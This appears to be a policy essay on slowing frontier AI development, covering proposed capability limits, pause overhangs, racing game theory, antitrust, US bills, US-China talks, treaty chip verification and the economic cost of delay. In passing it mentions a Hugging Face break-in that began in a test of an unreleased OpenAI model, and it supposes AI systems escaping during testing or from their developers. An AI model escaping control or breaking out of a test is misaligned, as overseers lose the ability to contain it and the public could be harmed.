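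Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that they will not exceed until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks pretraining methods could advance very rapidly "as soon as 2027" and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

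A developer can't escape a limit on perplexity by finding a more efficient method, as it can with a limit on the size of training runs. But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training and from letting models reason before they answer. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress of the next three years.

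Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki acknowledges many of these weaknesses and wants to use other measurements too.

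Deciding where to set the first limit is harder. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. A limit at 0.7 would therefore be cautious, but Altman and Brockman do not propose a number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they settle these details, nobody can estimate how much the proposal would delay AI progress.

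### Would progress jump after a pause?

A common objection to pauses is that they create an "overhang". Chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, so when the pause ends, developers can use everything that has accumulated and progress jumps. People would then have to deal with a much more capable model without having learned from the ones in between.

Suppose a company trains a new model every six months, each with twice the effective compute of the last. If its latest model used 1 unit, it would train models with 2, 4 and 8 units over the next 18 months. Suppose a government then forbids new training runs until month 18. The ban's effect depends on how fast chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime.

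| Growth of chips and ideas during the pause | Units available at month 18 | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8 | None |
| Half speed | 2.8 | 9 months |
| None | 1 | 18 months |

In the first row, the pause is worse than no pause, because the 8-unit model arrives at the same time and safety researchers never get to study the 2-unit and 4-unit models. The AI Futures Project expects a milder version of this from Anthropic's pretraining delay, with research continuing and making up nearly all the lost time.

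Growth would probably slow in a long pause, though. Researchers learn a lot from training large models, so they would probably find fewer good ideas without that training. Investors might also pay for fewer chips if companies could not use them to build better products. Neither effect would matter much in a six-week pause, because companies order chips long in advance and researchers already have plenty of ideas to test.

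The objection is weaker against measures that slow research. A research compute cap reduces the number of new ideas as well as new models. A waiting period also slows the search for ideas, because researchers have to work without their best AI model for a while. Neither measure stops chips from accumulating, so AI progress could still jump, though by less, if a government suddenly lifted either one.

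A government could also prevent the jump by controlling how companies resume. Suppose that from month 18 each new model may use at most twice as much effective compute as the last one, with six months between models. The company trains its 2-unit model in month 18, its 4-unit model in month 24 and its 8-unit model in month 30. The 8-unit model arrives 12 months later than it would have without the pause, even if chips and ideas accumulated at full speed, and researchers can study both earlier models first. But the government would have to enforce this limit after the pause, because any company that ignored it could still use the accumulated chips and ideas.

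## Would competitors and other countries keep to a slowdown?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and a country may lose its lead. American AI companies would probably keep to a slowdown that a law imposed on all of them. They have weaker reasons to keep promises to one another, some of which antitrust law may forbid. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI accidents, but not to slow down. The American lead is only about half a year, so China would soon catch up if the United States slowed down alone.

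### Two versions of the same game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. In this invented scoring, each gets 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing also endangers everyone, so both developers lose more points whenever at least one races. The table gives a developer's score when that loss is 1 point and when it is 3.

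| Developer | Rival | Score if the danger costs 1 | Score if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | −1 | −3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 |

If the danger takes away 1 point, the developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

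If the danger subtracts 3 points, racing is still the better choice when the rival races, but slowing down is better when the rival slows down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the danger subtracts more than 2 points.

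In the stag hunt, each developer's decision depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing scores 6*p* − 3 on average and racing scores 3*p* − 1, so slowing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. An inspector who raises a developer's confidence that its rival is slowing from 50% to 90% can therefore change its decision without punishing anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if it were sure its rival was slowing, so inspection helps only if somebody punishes cheating. Cheating gains a developer 1 point, so a 2-point penalty deters it if inspectors catch more than half of the cheats.

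The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust that they will all slow down. If it has five, and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

The players may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks it subtracts 3 points and the other thinks it subtracts 1, the second will race, and the first then does best to race too. Convincing a rival that AI is dangerous can therefore matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

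### What a company gives up

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The leading American companies are so close together that one of them can lose its place after even a short delay. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning about self-regulation, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

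Amodei thinks that a company can also make its rivals more cautious, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account, but evaluators are fairly cheap. A company that copies a delay has to give up research time and perhaps sales, so a rival's example is less likely to persuade it. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

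### Antitrust law

Companies could reassure one another by agreeing to slow down together. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow down could look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the July letter and the public replies supporting Amodei from the heads of the other companies. They don't object to a company slowing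 down on its own. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing anything more specific, such as dates.

Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

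Antitrust officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies can already work together on safety because the law does not prohibit it. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes both men, points out that although companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats under a 2014 policy statement, the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

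A law requiring every developer to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another.

### From promises to law

Embedded evaluators could give companies some of the confidence in each other that they need in a stag hunt. For example, an evaluator at Anthropic could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic was observing its 14-day waiting period, without revealing how Anthropic's models work. But if evaluators are there by invitation, the company can limit what they see or ask them to leave. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the Democratic senator Adam Schiff called for a law requiring independent monitors at every such company.

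The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as voluntary. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Audits will slow development only if someone acts on the findings.

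Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except for the last row, which comes from *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

| Bill | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Put its own evaluators in companies, block models, and limit how fast capabilities or the resources behind them grow | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
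| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a model's release | Introduced by Schiff on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block dangerous models, but without binding safety standards | Republican co-author has not backed the revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee since July, with sponsors from both parties |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider much too slow.

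The Kill Switch Act has a different gap, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the act might not have applied to it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could still veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A few Republicans are already interested. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senator Josh Hawley was pressing in September for a vote on an AI bill he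 had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. But an override would take many more Republicans, so a law that slows AI is unlikely unless Trump accepts it or another serious incident changes votes.

### Do the leading companies want protection from competition?

Some critics accuse the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, since expensive safety standards would hurt smaller rivals and limits on chip exports hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. EconoTimes adds that a pause might delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and give the companies time to recover their spending. If progress were stalling anyway, the companies could also use safety as an excuse for the slowdown.

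Critics of the companies can point to a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the blueprint, Congress would write several state AI laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

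But the bills now in Congress don't look as if the companies wrote them. None of the three described by Hashim and colleagues would override stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so start-ups would be exempt. METR's evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster also conflicts with the suggestion that progress is stalling.

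The effect on competition depends on the rule. Costly audits for every developer would protect large companies, whereas a waiting period for each new frontier model would hold back the leaders while weaker companies catch up. Self-interest is therefore a less convincing explanation when a leading company supports a waiting period, unless the company expects the rule to hurt its rivals more.

### How long could the United States slow down alone?

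Estimates of the American lead are rough. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. In British government tests in mid-2026, two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate for released models. The true lead could be longer because Anthropic has stopped general release of its newest frontier models, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

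If its rivals don't slow down, a leading country can delay its own progress by only as much as its lead before they overtake it. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep up their present speed. China would catch up in six months if the Americans stopped, or in 12 months if they continued at half speed. In both cases, the Americans would have given up six months of progress by the time China caught up.

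Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is more than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project expects even his proposed waiting period to cause a delay of up to about five months, which could use up most of the lead. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depended on copying American advances, because an American slowdown would then slow them too. Lifland wants a slowdown far longer than the lead, so he thinks it probably requires an agreement with China.

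### China's response and the talks

China's first public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", and that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused those making them of "fearmongering". The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Much of this criticism concerned China's exclusion, and does not establish that China would refuse a slowdown it had helped to design.

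Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

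US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced AI models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

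Neither government has publicly offered to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". In the game, a player who treats the danger as small, as he does, will race whatever the other side promises. Sharing test results could still help, since evidence from their own experts might persuade both governments that the danger is greater than they thought.

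### How inspectors might check a treaty

In 2023, Andrea Miotti drafted a treaty that would limit computing power for AI worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed draft from MIRI. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until the technology could be made safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council.

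The treaty would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

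At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to those sites and would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the need for visits. To find undeclared chips, governments would examine sales records and electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and encourage whistleblowers. The United States and China could each gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely on the other's claims.

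The next table gives a rough idea of how well chips would have to be tracked. Its figures are based on an assumed speed of 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, and its costs on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

| Hidden H100 chips | Approximate cost | Time to reach the illegal level |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 4 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 5 months |
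| 1,600 | $50 million | 2 weeks |

A government could probably hide 160 chips in an ordinary building. Doing so would break the treaty, but the chips would not produce a model more advanced than those that already exist. A training run a hundred times larger would need 16,000 chips for about five months, and their electricity use would be harder to conceal.

Better methods would make cheating easier by reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep the same protection. Their draft therefore bans research that would make general AI models more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills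 for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the plan, because new ideas can't be detected by looking for large buildings or heavy electricity use.

A country could also break the treaty openly. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, but a country could use those chips to restart AI development quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a restart might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

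In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Developers seem closer to that point now, so inspectors would probably have more to check than the plan assumes.

### Relying on a lead instead

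Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. A country that relies on a lead does not have to trust inspectors, and export controls can make the lead last longer. If a chip shortage held Chinese progress to 80% of its normal speed, American companies could also slow to 80% and keep the same lead indefinitely. But the lead makes AI safer only if American companies do slow down, and Trump wants to keep the lead by going fast.

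The controls have also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, until the Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House want to add tighter chip limits to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the best chips or renting time on them from abroad.

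Tighter controls may make China less willing to cooperate. Its commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But China might accept limits on AI in exchange for access to chips, which gives the United States something to bargain with.

A treaty would also need some of the same measures as export controls. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would keep chips from countries that refused to join, and its inspectors would need to know where existing chips were. In November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, in order to enforce American export rules.

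## What does delay cost, and when is it worth the price?

Delaying AI means more deaths if AI is going to cure diseases, and lower incomes if AI is going to speed up economic growth. A simple calculation suggests that a year's delay is worth the lives lost if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points, and a much smaller reduction would probably be enough. Economists and philosophers using fuller models reach very different answers. They disagree mainly about how much extra wealth is worth, whether AI will lengthen lives, and whether people who don't exist yet should count.

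### What people would give up

Opponents of delay say that patients would wait longer for treatments, economies would grow more slowly, and whoever slowed down would fall behind competitors. Falling behind differs from the other two harms because a rival gains what the slower company or country loses. It matters to everyone else only if the new leader is more reckless or uses its lead to do harm, and the problem largely disappears if all competitors slow down together.

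Some of AI's benefits have already arrived. When the Stanford economist Charles Jones wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), scientists were using AI to study how proteins fold and to look for drugs. Programmers now write much of their code with it. A pause in training new models would not take these benefits away, so the loss would be almost entirely benefits that people expect but have not yet seen.

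The forecast benefits of AI are much larger than those seen so far. Amodei thinks AI could soon cure most major diseases, while American economic growth has so far stayed about average. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), uses a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual American growth. At the low end, delaying that extra growth by a year would leave people about 0.6% poorer at any later date than they would otherwise have been. That is $240 a year for someone who would have spent $40,000. If AI instead raised growth from 2% to 10%, as Jones supposes it might, the same delay would cost that person about 7%, or $2,900.

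Health benefits would also take time to reach patients. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. But he doubts that AI just short of that level would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, patients lose little from a year without better AI.

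### A break-even calculation

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die worldwide each day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of a population of slightly more than eight billion.

Let *f* be the fraction of these deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. A one-year delay then results in the deaths of 0.75% × *f* of the people now alive. If the delay also lowers the risk that AI kills everyone, each percentage point of reduction saves, on average, 1% of the people now alive. So the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that risk by more than 0.75 × *f* percentage points.

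| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*f*) | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

The right value of *f* is the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, even if it saves few people at first. Suppose AI would prevent no deaths in its first year, 10% in its second, 20% in its third and 30% in every year after that. Delaying this whole schedule by a year would cause extra deaths in the second, third and fourth years, each time equal to 10% of the deaths that would occur in a year without AI. The total is 30% of one year's deaths.

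In the invented example given earlier, a slowdown cuts the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%. That reduction would justify a delay of 16 months even if AI could prevent every death, and about 13 years if AI could prevent 10% of deaths. The calculation doesn't show whether extra time would reduce the risk at all.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally. Many of the people new treatments would save are old and might gain only 10 years, whereas Bostrom has estimated that the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. Counting years of life instead of lives would then lower the break-even point to a quarter of the figures in the table. But if AI could stop ageing, an 85-year-old would have as much to gain as anyone else, and the original figures would be about right.

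Growth and illness are missing too, as are AI disasters that kill some people but not everyone, and wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent. The largest omission is everyone who would live in the future if humanity survives.

### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to count those future people. He imagined civilisation spreading through the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own. He calculated that each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if every inhabitant were an ordinary biological human.

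Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a negligible part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he thought that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, almost any pause that made AI safer would be justified.

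The argument assumes that it is bad for a possible happy person never to exist. Many people don't accept this, or think it much less bad than the death of someone who is already alive. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that their view, which philosophers call person-affecting, requires weighing the danger that people die in a catastrophe against the danger that they die of old age while waiting for better technology.

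Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but in a 2026 paper Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching it now and never, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

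Since a delay can be temporary, Bostrom also calculates how long it is best to wait. If the chance of disaster is 20% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. A 50% chance would justify waiting more than nine years. Waiting is pointless in most of his cases if safety research is very slow, and it doesn't need to be long if the research is very fast.

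These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40, or 2.5%, a year. This gives the right average for the years they have left, but it would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number in his own introduction. His formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m* and *n* are the death rates before and after superintelligence. The next table compares some waits listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those from the same formula when *m* is 0.75%.

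| Risk of disaster today | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the longer estimated waits are somewhat too long. But over the first few years, the rate will be much closer to 0.75% than to 2.5%. Even someone who cares only about living people may therefore have reason to wait years if the risk is high and safety research is progressing steadily.

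Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can study the system itself. This is good advice only if they can study it safely. If a system could escape during testing, the pause would come too late.

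Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The paper does favour speed in many cases, but Bostrom warns in the preface that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. In a comment under the online version, a writer who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. The two papers answer different moral questions, so they don't contradict each other.

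Bostrom also says that finding a way to slow ageing without superintelligence could greatly strengthen the case for delay, because people could then wait longer for a safe version, perhaps 50 years. He thinks less advanced AI might help scientists find one. A government that wanted both safety and longer lives could therefore fund medical research that uses existing models while restricting more powerful ones.

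He warns that a badly planned pause could itself do harm. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. If governments exempted national security, they could push AI work into the military, with less public oversight. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which would give up AI's benefits altogether.

### How much risk is growth worth?

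Jones asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In his simpler model, they decide how many years, *T*, to run a powerful but risky AI. Each year, the AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and has a probability *d* of ending the world. Humanity survives all *T* years with probability e^(−*dT*), and if it does, people consume e^(*gT*) times as much as they do now.

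The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, a ratio Jones calls *v*. He uses typical American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption, so *v* is about six.

He first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that doubling someone's consumption always improves their life by the same amount, however rich they already are. On this assumption *v* is also the utility of a year of life today, and it rises to *v* + *gT* after *T* years of growth. Running the AI for another year adds *g* to this utility but brings a probability *d* of losing all of it. People should therefore stop when *d*(*v* + *gT*) equals *g*, which gives

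*T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

or zero if the result is negative. With a yearly risk of 1%, growth of 10% and *v* equal to 6, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, but the chance of surviving is only e^(−0.4), or 67%. People would be accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in order to become extremely rich.

If the yearly risk is 2%, *T* is 50 − 60 = −10, so they should not run the AI at all. They should run it for some time only if the risk is below *g*/*v*, or about 1.7% a year. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

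The answer also depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher if the value falls faster. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
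| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 2, Jones's measure of utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and equals 1 today. Life today scores 6, and no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7. A person would be foolish to take a one-in-three chance of losing 6 to gain at most 1. This seems to describe most people better than logarithmic utility, under which a large enough fortune would justify almost any gamble.

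Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than money does. In Jones's second model, people either accept a single risk of extinction in exchange for AI or do without it. When γ is 2 and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%. This is because people who already have plenty of money gain little from more of it, but can still gain a great deal from another century of life.

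So the case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth. If the danger is extinction, lost growth is a fairly weak argument against a slowdown, but the prospect of AI curing most diseases is a stronger one. The medical argument also requires the cures to depend on the dangerous AI, because people would not have to take the risk if researchers could find the same cures with safer models.

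In Jones's model, poorer people have more reason to gamble because extra consumption benefits them more. Bostrom similarly thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A delay chosen by comfortable people in rich countries could therefore do the most harm to people in these groups, though a failed launch would kill them too.

Jones's results show whether AI is worth a given risk but not how long to wait for a safer version, though he notes that waiting may be best. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and published a corrected version, in which some pauses are worthwhile. The correction is a reason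 not to rely on any one of these models for the exact length of a delay.

### Learning before it is too late

Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast companies should adopt a new technology that might prove harmful. In their model, an economy has many sectors, such as education or finance, and each can keep its old technology or adopt the new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to stop students from using them.

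People can learn about the technology's risk by waiting. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, they can lower their estimate to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The more damage a disaster would do in a sector, the longer that sector should wait to adopt the technology, so that people can be more confident it is safe.

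A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain is greater than the expected loss. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it after a disaster. At the start, a sector that uses it has only a 0.5% chance each year (20% × 5% × 50%) of being stuck with a disaster. But the damage could be up to five times the value of the sector's output, and it would continue every year. In this example, full adoption takes about 40 years.

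Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay makes little difference to their total value. If the new technology's growth rate is 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because other people bear some of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology according to the harm it could do in each sector, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower.

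The case for waiting is much weaker if companies can easily stop using the technology. If a disaster would harm a sector less than the technology benefits it, faster improvement becomes a reason for faster adoption, although gradual adoption is still best. Quick adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse.

The argument also depends heavily on how people learn about AI's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that warning signs appear at the same rate whether one sector or every sector uses the technology. If people instead learn about the risks mainly by using AI, the Collingridge dilemma applies, and a limited trial where mistakes are easy to undo is better than a complete halt.

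This reasoning fits AI in schools better than it fits loss of control. In the model, a sector that has not adopted the technology avoids the damage, but a hospital that refused to use AI would be no safer from an AI system that had escaped from its developer. The model also leaves out rival countries.

Governments could instead let companies proceed and make them pay for any harm they cause. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that such liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases. Liability suits harm that a company can afford to pay for, but it would do little to prevent a disaster that bankrupted the company or destroyed the courts.

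### Slowing automation while workers adjust

A slower pace can also help workers whose jobs AI takes over. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that companies automate too quickly, even by a standard that gives no weight to reducing inequality. Their argument starts from the difficulties of displaced workers, who need time to move to a new occupation and struggle to borrow money until their income recovers.

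Suppose the interest rate is 4%, so a company treats $100 today as equal to $104 next year. A displaced worker who can't borrow and has rent to pay might gladly give up $150 next year to get $100 today. Companies that automate now lower workers' income when the workers need it most, and don't consider this when deciding how fast to automate. Slowing automation moves some of the workers' income into those years.

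Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American data, including changes in wages since 1980. In their model, half of the eventual automation takes place within 16 years if the government does not intervene, but the best pace would take 22 years. The government achieves that pace with a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25, because there is no reason to keep it after workers have adjusted.

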